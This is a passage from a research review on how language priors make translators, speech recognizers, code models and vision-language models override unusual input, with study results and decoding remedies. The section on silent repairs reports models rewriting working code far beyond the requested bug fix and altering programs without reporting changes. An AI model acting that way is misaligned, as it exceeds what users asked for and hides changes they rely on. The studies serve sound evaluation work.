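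A higher COMET score doesn't prove that the model followed the guidelines. One tweet reads "Dzeko smiling after the loss, niceeee", and the human translator wrote "schööön". Without guidelines, Gemma left the English "niceeee" in its German sentence. When prompted to preserve stretched words, it instead wrote a plain "nett" ("nice"). The sentence's score still rose from 78.28 to 86.68, probably because the English word had been replaced with a German one.

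Scoring without a reference doesn't solve the problem. COMET-Kiwi, a version of COMET that compares the translation only with the source, gave its lowest scores to translations made under PFSMB's guidelines, which preserve more non-standard language than the other guidelines do. When style doesn't matter, Nishimwe and colleagues suggest using several references that vary in how standard their language is. When it does, they suggest giving the same guidelines to the translator and to a language model that judges the result.

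Guidelines also can't help if the model can't interpret the source. In one French post, "stoplé" imitates a hurried pronunciation of "s'il te plaît" ("please"). Gemma translated "Thomas stoplé qitte nabila" as "Thomas stopped, quit Nabila", with and without guidelines. It probably substituted a familiar word more easily because it didn't recognize the unusual one, as with the recognizer that turned "Eccleshill" into "a cool little".

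### An earlier test with shuffled sentences

Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Sometimes We Want Translationese*, tried to measure the same tendency with a perturbation test. They argued that a translator should sometimes keep the oddities of its source, for example to show language learners their own mistakes or to preserve the word order of a poem. They rearranged the words of English sentences, translated the results, and computed two scores:

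**robustness = average similarity between translation(shuffled source) and reference**

**faithfulness = average similarity between translation(shuffled source) and shuffled reference**

A translator that repairs the sentence should score high on robustness, and one that reproduces the disorder should score high on faithfulness. They measured similarity mainly with BLEU, which counts the runs of one to four words that two texts share.

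They rearranged the sentences in 16 ways:

- Four ignored grammar. They shuffled the whole sentence, shuffled its first or second half, or reversed it.
- Eight used parts of speech, for example swapping nouns with each other, exchanging nouns and verbs, or moving a verb to the front.
- Four used the sentence's grammatical tree, by mirroring it and reading it off in three different orders, or by rotating it around its root.

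The full reversal of "Tom said he couldn't find a decent place to live" is "live to place decent a find n't could he said Tom".

Parthasarathi and colleagues tested the OPUS models, a family of neural translators, on translation from English into seven languages. On average, robustness was higher than faithfulness for every language and every rearrangement. They conclude that these systems strongly tend to repair their input.

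That conclusion is probably too strong, because the shuffled reference is an unfair standard. Suppose we swap the nouns in "the dog bit the man". The correct French translation of the new sentence is "l'homme a mordu le chien". But swapping the nouns in the French reference, "le chien a mordu l'homme", gives "le homme a mordu l'chien", which is ungrammatical. The correct translation shares no run of four words with this shuffled reference, even if "l'" counts as a word, so it would get a very poor faithfulness score.

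Random shuffles are even worse, because the two languages usually need different numbers of words and the same random order cannot be applied to both. A reversed sentence does have a definite counterpart in the other language, so it is not surprising that reversed sentences, along with one of the mirrored trees, produced the highest faithfulness scores.

The robustness score has the opposite weakness, because even a word-for-word translation will share many runs of words with the normal reference if the rearrangement moves only a few small words. Robustness was highest when only words such as "to" and "a" changed places. One would need to know what a strictly literal translation would score before treating those high scores as evidence of repair.

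Many of the shuffled sentences also have no clear meaning. A translator that receives "live to place decent a find n't could he said Tom" has to guess what the writer meant or produce nonsense, so repairing it doesn't count as overriding here. Sentences with swapped nouns are a better test because they are usually grammatical and have a clear but different meaning.

### When the words are normal and the content is not

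Parthasarathi and colleagues use the example "The man bit the dog". The event is unusual, but the sentence has no misspelling, slang or odd grammar to normalize, and a translation in which the dog bites the man is wrong.

Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, measured how much an implausible sentence affects the translation of a single word. They put 150 familiar Mandarin nouns into sentence templates and asked nine language models to translate the sentences into English. The noun made sense in some sentences but not in others, such as when the word for "programmer" appeared in a sentence about ripeness. The models gave the usual translation of the noun in 85.56% of the sensible sentences but only 71.00% of the implausible ones, and the rate fell for every model.

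This is fairly direct evidence that plausibility affects translation, because the Mandarin word was the same in both kinds of sentence. But we can't tell from it how many of the misses happened because plausibility overrode the input. The scoring checked for a list of accepted English words, so a model that left the noun out or chose an unlisted synonym would also count as a miss. Such misses happen even when the word doesn't conflict with its context, as the 14% missed in sensible sentences show.

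Wu and colleagues then added a rule to the prompt that gave the noun a new meaning, for example that the word for "programmer" means "apple". The models used the new meaning in 64.29% of cases when the sentence suited the old meaning and in 85.86% when it suited the new one, a gap of about 22 points. Weakening the rule from "means" to "may mean" widened the gap to about 36 points. A system that combines evidence with expectation should behave this way, relying more on context when the evidence is weaker.

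Even when instructed in the prompt to ignore any new rule, the models used the new meaning in 59.70% of cases. An explicit statement in the prompt can therefore outweigh a very strong prior learned in training. This is useful for anyone who wants to give a translator a glossary, but it is a risk if the glossary contains mistakes.

Real translations contain similar errors. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines translated versions of MMLU, a large set of exam questions for testing language models. One medical question describes a 14-year-old boy who is embarrassed because he has grown breasts. The French version starts with "il" ("he") but later calls him "cette patiente", a female patient. The English word "patient" doesn't show gender, but French requires one, and the translator chose the gender usually associated with breasts instead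 of the one given earlier in the question. This changes the diagnosis the question is about. In a Danish version of a law question, a plot of 200 acres later becomes 200 hectares, about two and a half times as large. This may be because hectares are more familiar in Denmark, but it could also be a simple slip.

The same tendency can help when the source text is wrong. *LLMs Are Zero-Shot Context-Aware Simultaneous Translators* (2024) gives an example in which a speech recognizer wrote "terrorists like Hamas and his bala". The language model Llama-3 translated this into German with "Hezbollah", while the older translator NLLB wrote "seine Bala" ("his Bala"). Llama-3 was surely right about what the speaker had said. But a translator that sees only text can't distinguish a recognizer's mistake from something strange that a speaker really said, so a system that corrects such mistakes will sometimes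 also change correctly transcribed speech.

### Data that the model takes to be false

If improbable content is harder for models to reproduce, they should make more mistakes when they have to write something they would classify as false. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short "subject, relation, object" statements based on local Czech and Slovak knowledge. Counterfactual versions swapped in other real people, places or dates, and fictional versions used invented ones. Nine open models turned the statements into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a small Slavic language spoken in Germany.

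Another language model, Kimi K3, rated each sentence's faithfulness to the data on a scale from 1 to 5. On average across matched items, sentences based on counterfactual data scored 0.049 points lower than those based on factual data, and sentences based on fictional data scored 0.030 points lower. Telling the models to treat the data as authoritative and not to correct anything made almost no difference.

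Even this small penalty may come from the judge. On a sample that people had also rated, Kimi's scores were higher than the human ratings by 0.35 points for factual sentences but only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. The 0.19-point gap between those figures is about four times the penalty. Scores from a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave a much larger penalty of 0.177, but they agreed less well with the human ratings.

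Still, an average can hide rare but serious errors, just as a word error rate can hide errors in names. If one sentence in 80 fell from a perfect 5 to a 1 and the rest stayed the same, the average would drop by only 0.05. Some such errors did occur. For example, when the data gave 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the historically correct year.

The experiment suggests that a language model can usually write a false statement when given false input. It is weaker evidence about translation, because the models only had to put names and values into a sentence, and copying a date is easier than working out who did what to whom in another language. The facts were also deliberately obscure, so in many cases a model may have had no firm expectation for the input to contradict. When asked to sort the statements into factual, fictional and counterfactual,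 the models were right only 33% to 54% of the time, and guessing would give about 33%. A boy with breasts or a ripe programmer conflicts with knowledge that is much more common.

### Translating dialect

A translation system has to interpret a dialect before it can render it. One option is to convert the source to the standard language first. *ViDia2Std* (2026) pairs Vietnamese dialect sentences with standard versions, compares five models trained for this conversion, and finds that the multilingual model mBART-large-50 does it best. But a translation system that works only from the standard version can't convey the dialect.

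Producing dialect is harder than understanding it, according to *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech* (2025), which translates standard Korean into regional varieties. A dialect sentence and its standard version often share most of their text, so a system that barely changes the standard sentence can score higher on common measures of overlap than one that makes a real attempt at the dialect. The paper therefore adds programs that identify the dialect of the output, and the model tries again if it has produced the wrong variety.

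### Common words and an author's style

A machine translator may keep the meaning of a text but repeatedly choose the more common word. Each choice may be correct on its own, but together they reduce variety. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) points out that the usual translation metrics aren't designed to detect this loss, since variety isn't a property of a single translation.

*Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation* (Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove, 2026) compares human-written Dutch with machine translations of 1,000 English sentences from each of three kinds of text. One of its measures, MTLD, is roughly the average number of words a text runs before it becomes too repetitive, so a higher number means a more varied vocabulary.

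| Text | Human Dutch | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 103.2 | 100.8 | 104.2 | 97.2 |
| Poetry | 182.6 | 159.2 | 162.4 | 122.8 |
| Literature | 131.4 | 127.6 | 132.5 | 117.0 |

The older translation model mBART had the poorest vocabulary throughout. The two large language models came close to the human texts in news and literature, but the gap was large in poetry. The poetry comparison is uneven because the Dutch poems were the originals and the English sources were translations of them. The models' output was therefore compared with a poet's own words, which a human translator might not have matched either. Shterionov and colleagues also found that the newer models' translations resembled one another more than they resembled the human texts, so switching between models may not restore much variety.

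A varied vocabulary does not guarantee a good style either. *Optimising ChatGPT for creativity in literary translation* (2025) tested several prompts and settings for translating from English into four languages. A short request to translate "creatively" worked best, but human translations were still more creative. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) studied Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* in Italian and found that language models shifted the emotional tone of the original, especially at its most emotional moments. Human editing of the machine translation only partly restored the tone.

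*Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compared translations into 54 languages and found that machines translated more literally than people did, although recent language models have narrowed the gap considerably. Machines therefore don't always smooth a text more than people do. A literal translation isn't necessarily more faithful, since a word-for-word version of an idiom can lose the idiom's meaning. A human translator may also depart from the wording to keep a joke or a rhythm.

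Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, found a very weak negative correlation between fluency and faithfulness in about 130,000 translated paragraphs from 106 novels: −0.04 overall, and −0.09 in paragraphs of fewer than 100 words. They defined fluency as how closely a paragraph's grammar resembled that of novels originally written in English, and measured faithfulness with COMET-Kiwi. If a preference for smooth text were the main cause of unfaithful translation, the negative correlation should be clearly stronger. However, COMET-Kiwi gives higher scores to standard language, which makes it a doubtful measure of faithfulness in fiction.

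The trade-off between fluency and accuracy is much clearer when a model polishes a translation without access to the original. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) had language models revise literary translations in several rounds. When the models had only the translation, fluency scores rose by up to about three points, but in one such test accuracy fell from 91.3 to 86.1 after the first round and to 83.2 after the fourth. The model had only its language prior and the previous draft to guide each change, so it could not check whether a smoother phrase kept the original meaning.

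## Unusual code and exact copying

A copy of a computer program can keep everything in the original and usually has to, whereas a French translation can't keep an English misspelling. An odd line of code may be valid and what the programmer intended. In Python, changing "x[1:]" to "x[:1]" selects only the first item instead of everything after it, and the program may still run without an error. Copying code is therefore a good test of whether a language model reproduces its input or substitutes something more common.

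### When "print" means "length"

In Python, "len" returns the length of a value and "print" displays a value on the screen. A program can swap what the two names do with the line "len, print = print, len". After that line, a correct program must use "len(print(x))" to display the length of x.

| Code written after the swap | What Python does |
|---|---|
| len(print(x)) | Finds the length of x, then displays it |
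| print(len(x)) | Displays x itself, then stops with an error |

The second line is what almost any Python programmer would write. It fails here because `len(x)` now displays x and returns `None`, which has no length for `print` to measure.

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, made 1,000 test cases from real functions on GitHub. Each began with a line that swapped two built-in functions, followed by the function's name and description. They compared the probabilities that language models gave, as continuations, to the original code, which the swap had broken, and to a corrected version with the two names exchanged. Every model gave the broken code a higher probability in every test case.

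Accuracy was zero at every model size, but in the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models preferred the broken code more strongly. CodeGen, a family specialized in code, showed little change with size. OpenAI's Codex seemed to improve, though there were only two Codex models to compare. A larger model has probably learned the usual pattern more thoroughly, and one line at the top of the code is not enough to outweigh it.

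Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed chat models both versions and asked which was correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time, and two early Claude models 10% to 18%. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the models were consistently choosing the familiar code rather than guessing.

Some later models did no better. Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025), in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, report 1.65% for GPT-4o-mini and 2.80% for GPT-4.1-nano, compared with 3.35% for GPT-3.5. Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4.1-nano's score to 14.35% but GPT-4o-mini's only to 1.90%. Both are small models without built-in reasoning, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the strongest current models perform.

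*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) tested models' reliance on familiar names by removing them. It gave new names to functions from outside a piece of code and added a line linking each new name to the original function, so the program still worked the same way. Models got worse at summarizing the code and matching it to its documentation. The added line also changes the code, so the new names may not account for the whole drop.

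The swap test fits the definition of overriding because the first line determines which version is right. But the model has to apply a rule as well as read it, so weak reasoning could also produce the wrong answer.

### Copying long numbers

Copying needs no such reasoning, because the right answer is already in the prompt. However, some copying errors have nothing to do with expectation. Someone copying a long column of random digits may skip a row, copy one twice or stop too soon, although no digit is more expected than another. The prior has overridden the input only if a more plausible token replaces the right one. None of the three main studies of exact copying reports what share of errors are such replacements, but their designs put some limits on that share.

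In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open models lists of 100, 300 or 500 long decimals, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275, and asked for Python code that contained every number exactly. About 41% of the runs with 100 numbers were perfect, but none of the 4,400 runs with longer lists were.

| Model | Perfect runs, 100 numbers | Numbers copied (of 100) | Numbers copied (of 300) | Numbers copied (of 500) |
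|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 73.9% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0% | 99.9% | 52.9% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.5% | 99.7% | 11.3% | 1.0% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 0% | 36.4% | 13.4% | 4.8% |

This collapse is too steep to come from small errors adding up. If Llama 3.2 3B copied each further hundred numbers as reliably as the first, it would complete a list of 300 in about 84% of runs (0.945³). It never completed one, and its best run contained only half the numbers.

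The output contained none of the numbers in 45% of the runs with 300 numbers and 57% of those with 500. Other outputs held a long stretch of correct numbers and then stopped. Haque and colleagues suspect a limit on output length or a tendency to stop early. A server that cut off long prompts could cause similar failures.

The scoring checks only whether each number appears somewhere in the output. A number with one wrong digit counts the same as a number the model left out, so the results don't show how many errors came from the model's expectations. Probably few did, because a random decimal has no familiar version to replace it.

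### Losing one's place in a pattern

Much stronger models also make copying errors. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus on two tasks. One was to copy a string of 128 to 4,095 symbols drawn from an alphabet of two, and the other was to turn a list of 200 to 500 numbers into a Python list. All five models failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer ones. DeepSeek and Qwen ran without reasoning and Gemini with little, which may have lowered their scores.

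Wen and colleagues think that models keep their place partly by searching the source for the last few symbols they wrote and copying whatever follows. If a model has just written 0110, and 0110 occurs in five places in the source, it can easily jump to the wrong one. To test this on three of the models, the researchers made 1,000-symbol strings by repeating a short block, then flipped some symbols at random. Accuracy was lower when more of the repeated blocks remained intact.

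Overriding could also explain that result. In a string that mostly repeats "abba", a flipped symbol is unusual, and a model may write "abba" where the source has "abbb". The expectation would come from the string itself, not from training. Wen and colleagues score only whether the whole copy is exact, so their results can't show whether a model replaced a flipped symbol with the expected one or lost its place in the string.

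The list task is easier to interpret. Its lists repeat a cycle of 2 to 10 numbers without flips, so a model that continued the pattern would get every number right until the end. Most failures there probably come from writing too many or too few numbers, which can happen without a language prior.

Wen and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in how they represent position. The standard version numbers the tokens in one sequence. The new version gives each token a row and a column, so when source and copy are on separate lines, each copied symbol lines up with its original. In a test with strings much longer than those in training, the standard model with 1.4 billion parameters copied none of them correctly, while the new one copied 92% correctly. Both learned from the same text, so the language prior can hardly explain the difference.

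### Contracts, papers, code and random keys

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, used more realistic material. They built a benchmark to test CopyGen, a method for checking copied text against its source as the model writes. It has 765 test items in four groups:

- In the contract task, a model must find the requested clauses in a company filing and return them word for word in JSON, a structured data format.
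- In the literature task, it must return an exact passage from a scientific article.
- In the code task, it must briefly explain a piece of Python and then reproduce it.
- In the random task, it must copy a synthetic security key.

The table shows how often each model, without CopyGen, produced an exact match. The scoring ignores blank lines and, for code, differences in spacing.

| Model | Contracts | Papers | Code | Random keys |
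|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.7% | 68.3% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 77.2% | 80.4% | 67.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 19.2% | 41.4% | 96.1% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.3% | 80.0% | 65.5% | 81.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 41.8% | 80.0% | 90.8% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.0% | 77.2% | 97.4% | 99.2% |

DeepSeek copied nearly all the random keys but little more than half of the contract items. The contract task involves much more than copying, which is a more likely reason for the gap than expectation. The model also has to choose the right clauses, identify where each one ends and fit them into JSON. Expectation could produce a similar gap, because a model might well replace a contract phrase with a more usual one, while random keys have no ordinary version.

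Training results fit this explanation. After further training on 658 contract examples, Qwen3-4B rose from 5.7% to 90.1%. It may have learned to copy more faithfully, or it may have learned which text to return and in what form. The wording of the request also affected scores. On the same code, Qwen3-8B scored 80.4% with the original prompt and 71.2% and 89.5% with two paraphrases.

Zhang and colleagues describe two main kinds of error: a plausible token replaces the right one, or the copy continues past its end. They don't count either kind, so the benchmark can't show what share of errors comes from expectation. Their two worked examples don't show the effect of expectation either. In one, a model copying a random key wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv". "IPv" is the more familiar form, as in the internet standard IPv6, so the model seems to have replaced the expected text with a less likely version.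 In the other, a model stopped after the first sentence of a passage because the period looked like the end.

When a model wrote a wrong token in the middle of a copy, the right one usually had only a slightly lower logit. This could mean that a mild prior toward the wrong token was enough to cause the error, or that the model had not clearly identified its position in the text it was copying.

### Silent repairs

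If broken code is less probable than working code, a model might fix a bug while copying, editing or translating a program, without reporting the change. Many users would welcome the fix, but it could ruin a test that needs the bug or alter a correct line that only looked wrong.

There is little evidence either way on copying. None of the copying tests above uses source code with planted bugs. Zhang and colleagues used code from popular projects such as FastAPI and Starlette, which the models have very probably seen in training, so the source mostly matches what the models would predict anyway. A 97% score on that code is therefore weak evidence of how well they copy unusual code. A test that altered one operator in each function would give better evidence.

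There is better evidence about editing. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small bugs into each of 400 working Python functions and asked models to fix them. Since they had added the bugs themselves, they knew the smallest repair. They measured how much a model changed beyond it:

**excess edit = distance(model's version, buggy version) − distance(smallest repair, buggy version)**

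The distance is the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version. Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess was 0.195, roughly a fifth of the function. In one example, changing one line would have fixed the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Its version passed the same tests. Reviewers checked 100 of the repairs with large excess edits and judged the extra changes unnecessary in 82% of the cases they could decide.

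These models rewrote working code that they could see, but expectation may not be the main reason. The prompt ended "Fix and complete my function", which could be read as a request to add things. When Zhu and colleagues asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the excess fell by about a third, to 0.131, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 points. Much of the rewriting was therefore avoidable with a different instruction. The study also measured how much code changed, but not whether the new code was more typical than the old. *RepoDebug* (2025) likewise found that models debugging larger projects often changed code unrelated to the error, and suggests that some of them try to improve the code as a whole.

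The closest thing to a direct test of silent repair comes from translation between programming languages. In *Unlocking LLM Repair Capabilities Through Cross-Language Translation and Multi-Agent Refinement*, Luo, Klein and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 translate buggy contest programs into other languages, where they might be easier to repair. Before attempting any repair, they compared the test results of each program and its translation. They count 3,881 of 4,318 wrong-answer results (90%) as unchanged after translation, and report that very few wrong answers became correct.

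Most errors that had stopped a program from compiling, however, disappeared early in translation. One C program lacked a semicolon, and its Python translation worked because Python doesn't need one. Such errors disappeared even when the new language also required semicolons. The translator corrected the form and kept the content, much as a human translator would with a misspelling like "recieve".

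The 90% figure probably overstates how well translation preserves faulty logic. Luo and colleagues translated only bugs that DeepSeek-V3 had failed to fix directly. A model that can't fix a bug when asked is unlikely to fix it accidentally while translating, so easier bugs might well disappear more often.

### When the familiar code is the bug

Some evidence suggests that a language prior would repair code. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) found that language models rated buggy code as significantly less probable than other code, and that the code became more probable once programmers fixed it. But these results are averages over many bugs, and in some places the mistake may be more common than the correct code.

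*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) found that Codex and similar models produced known single-statement bugs up to twice as often as the known correct versions. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on code where programmers had made mistakes before. On average, the models produced about 151 correct completions and 149 buggy ones, and 44% of the bugs were identical to the historical ones.

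The models may have memorized those bugs. To find out, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, took 16,899 Java bugs, each paired with its fix, and checked which versions appeared in a public collection of training code. They then gave models the lines before each bug and had them generate five completions. Exact copies of the bug were far more common than exact copies of the fix, even when the training data contained only the fix or neither version. The imbalance was greater when the bug was in the training data, and only slightly smaller when the fix was.

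Memorization therefore explains only some of the preference for bugs. The models' probabilities for the two versions are harder to interpret. For one model, StarCoder2-7B, the table shows how often two measures favored the fix. One measure uses only the least probable token in each version, and the other (perplexity) averages over all the tokens.

| In the training data | Share of pairs | Least probable token favors the fix | Perplexity favors the fix |
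|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 67% | 76% | 57% |
| Both versions | 13% | 73% | 51% |
| Only the fix | 14% | 68% | 62% |
| Only the bug | 7% | 78% | 44% |

Al-Kaswan and colleagues take the first measure as a sign that the model "knows" the fix should be more probable. That reading seems too generous, because the measure favors the fix most often when the model has seen only the bug. This would be surprising if the measure tracked what the model had learned. Perplexity follows the training data much more closely.

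The choice of examples also affects the results. In every pair in this collection, a programmer wrote the bug after the same preceding lines, so a model that imitates programmers will tend to make the same mistake there. The results don't mean that bugs are more probable than correct code in general.

Completing a line also differs from copying one, because the input contains no correct line to override. These studies measure the prior itself and show that it can favor a mistake. When a programmer fixes a common bug, the corrected line may be less probable than the buggy one, so a model that later copies or edits the file could bring the bug back.

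## Reducing the weight of the prior

If a system overrides clear input because its prior is too strong, an obvious remedy is to give the prior less weight. In the noisy-channel formula, this means raising the prior to a power λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

**best text = the text that maximizes p(input given text) × p(text)^λ**

The system uses the full prior at λ = 1 and only the input at λ = 0. In the Thomsen example, the image favors Thomsen by 12 to 1 and the prior favors Thomson by 40 to 1, so the odds for Thomsen are 12 / 40^λ. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 raises those odds from 0.3 to about 1.9, so the system writes the rare name. The output changes from Thomson to Thomsen when λ falls below about 0.67, the value at which 40^λ equals 12.

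The same setting causes errors where the prior was right. Suppose a heavy smudge on the last word of "the sky was clear" makes the image favor "dear" by 40 to 1, while the prior favors "clear" by 1,000 to 1.

| λ | Odds for Thomsen | Odds for "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 4.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 12 | 0.03 |

With the full prior, the system restores "clear" but gets Thomsen wrong. Reducing the prior's weight, λ, to 0.5 fixes Thomsen, but the system no longer restores "clear". A λ of 0.6 gets both right, but only narrowly, and other words would need other values.

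Sometimes no value of λ works, because changing it only changes which name the system chooses when a scan is ambiguous. Among the 4,100 scanned names in the earlier example, 320 Thomsons had a badly inked letter that looked just like the "e" in Thomsen. With any λ below 0.67, the system reads all of them as Thomsen, and total errors go from 100 back to 324.

Halving the weight of the prior gives the same ranking as keeping the full prior and squaring the odds from the image. In the Thomsen example, 12² / 40 = 3.6, which also favors Thomsen. A lower λ therefore treats the image as stronger evidence than the system estimated. This is appropriate when the page is sharp and the system undervalues its letters, but not when the page really is blurred. Ideally, λ would depend on how clear each word is, but most of the methods below don't measure that.

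### Dividing out a learned prior

In a system with a separate language model, an engineer can set the prior's weight, λ, directly. A neural recognizer outputs p(text given sound), which already includes the prior, so the engineer has to estimate the prior and divide it out.

Speech researchers have reduced the weight of the prior for decades. McDermott, Sak and Variani (2020), in *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion*, trace the idea to hybrid recognizers of the 1990s, in which a neural network estimated the probability that each slice of sound belonged to a given state, roughly a part of a speech sound. These probabilities partly reflected how common each state was in the training data, so engineers divided each one by the state's frequency in that data. Suppose the network gives 30% to a state that makes up 10% of the training data and 20% to a state that makes up 1%. Dividing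 gives scores of 3 and 20, so the sound is stronger evidence for the rarer state. Engineers could then combine these scores with any language model.

McDermott and colleagues' density ratio method does the same for whole texts:

1. Train a recognizer on recordings and transcripts from one source.
2. Train a language model on those transcripts alone, as an estimate of the prior the recognizer has learned.
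3. Train another language model on text like the speech to be recognized.
4. While decoding, subtract the old model's score and add the new one's.

**score = log p(text given sound) − a × log p_old(text) + b × log p_new(text)**

A recognizer trained on 190,000 hours of YouTube audio had a word error rate of 17.5% on spoken search queries. Shallow fusion, which adds a language model of search queries without subtracting anything, lowered the rate to 14.5%, and the density ratio method lowered it to 12.5%.

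If both language models were exact, the correct weights under Bayes' rule would be a = b = 1. But in tuning tests that kept the two weights equal, the error rate was about 18% at a weight of 0, 13% at 0.5 and 16% at 1. This is probably because the YouTube language model only roughly matches what the recognizer learned, so subtracting it in full removes too much.

Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, estimate the internal language model from the recognizer itself. At each step they zero out the audio's contribution to the network and use its prediction as the internal language model's score. They subtract that score from the recognizer's and add an outside language model's, as in the density ratio method. This requires no additional training of the recognizer and no separate model of its training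 transcripts.

They tried it on two recognizers, an encoder-decoder and a transducer, both trained on 30,000 hours of speech from Microsoft services. A transducer has one network for the sound, another for the text written so far and a third that joins them. The table shows word error rates on clean recordings of audiobooks, a kind of speech that was not in the training data.

| Method | Transducer | Encoder-decoder |
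|---|---|---|
| Recognizer alone | 8.97% | 8.61% |
| Add an outside language model | 7.53% | 5.33% |
| Density ratio | 6.74% | 5.09% |
| Subtract the estimated internal model | 6.36% | 4.87% |

For the encoder-decoder, most of the improvement came from adding the outside model, and subtracting the internal one contributed only about half a point. The subtraction mattered more for the transducer.

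It is also unclear how well the estimate captures the prior. Meng and colleagues measured its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. On text like the recognizers' training transcripts, an ordinary language model trained on those transcripts had a perplexity of 30, compared with 99 for the transducer without sound and 797 for the encoder-decoder without sound. The encoder-decoder's decoder normally uses sound, so its predictions without it may reveal little about how it weighs likely text in normal use. *Acoustic Model Fusion for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2023) also warns that this kind of estimate may be too simple and imprecise.

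*An Empirical Study of Language Model Integration for Transducer based Speech Recognition* (Zheng, An and colleagues, 2022) raises a related problem with the density ratio method. Earlier studies suggest that transducers learn only a weak language model that depends mainly on the last few tokens. Subtracting a strong model that uses the whole sentence would then subtract patterns the recognizer never learned. Zheng and colleagues therefore subtract a weak model instead.

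### One prior in place of another

These methods subtract one prior but add another. In all eight results Meng and colleagues report for their method, the added outside model had more weight than the subtracted internal model. For the transducer in the table, the weights were 0.30 for the outside model and 0.14 for the internal one.

Whether this makes the recognizer more likely to output Thomsen depends on the outside text. If that text also has 40 Thomsons for every Thomsen, those weights lower the odds for Thomsen from 0.3 to about 0.17, so the recognizer becomes more likely to override the name. If the outside text comes from an archive where Thomsen is 40 times as common as Thomson, the odds rise to about 1.5. A lower word error rate therefore doesn't show that a recognizer relies less on its prior, because the prior may just fit the test data better.

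A better-matched prior is an improvement for most users, and it can help with rare words too. *Acoustic Model Fusion* notes that an external language model can raise the probability of words that seldom occur in the recordings, because it learns from much more text. *Understanding Zero-shot Rare Word Recognition Improvements Through LLM Integration* (2025) compared a transducer with a recognizer built on a large language model. Their overall accuracy was about equal, but the recognizer with the language model did significantly better on rare words. A wide range of text contains many words that a speech collection lacks, so a model trained on it may give those words a reasonable probability where a narrower model gives them almost none. Reducing the weight of the prior would not have enabled the recognizer that wrote "a cool little" to spell "Eccleshill".

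### Contrastive decoding

Vision-language models rarely come with an outside language model to swap in. Contrastive decoding estimates the prior by running the same model on a spoiled version of the input, and then penalizes tokens that remain likely without the evidence. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced a widely used version called VCD. At each step, it works like this:

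1. Compute the logits for the next token from the original image.
2. Compute them again from a copy of the image covered in random noise.
3. Combine the two, as below.
4. Discard any token that the original image made less than a tenth as probable as the top token.
5. Choose among the rest.

**new logit = (1 + α) × logit with the image − α × logit with the noisy image**

Leng and colleagues usually set α to 1. If the noise removed all the evidence and left only the prior, their method would rank readings as the λ calculation does with λ = 1 / (1 + α). An α of 1 would then correspond to λ = 0.5, and Thomsen would rank first. In practice the noise leaves some of the evidence, so the method subtracts part of that too.

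The fourth step is there because a model's predictions from a noisy image still reflect grammar and common sense, and penalizing all of them could produce nonsense. But the cut-off also prevents VCD from correcting the strongest cases of overriding. If a model with the image in view rates "the" 35 times as likely as "thew", then "thew" falls below the cut-off and VCD can't choose it. "Thomsen" stays above the cut-off because "Thomson" is only about three times as likely.

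Leng and colleagues designed VCD to stop models from describing objects that aren't in a picture. On POPE, a test that asks whether a given object is present, it raised F1 by up to 7.4 points. The baseline sampled tokens in proportion to their probability, so it sometimes chose unlikely ones. VCD's cut-off removes most unlikely tokens, so part of the gain may come from the cut-off rather than the contrast. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that contrastive decoding does not reduce hallucinated objects.

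Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, remove the image altogether instead of adding noise. Their method, M3ID, adds a multiple of the image gain to each token's score:

**score = log p(token with the image) + w × image gain**

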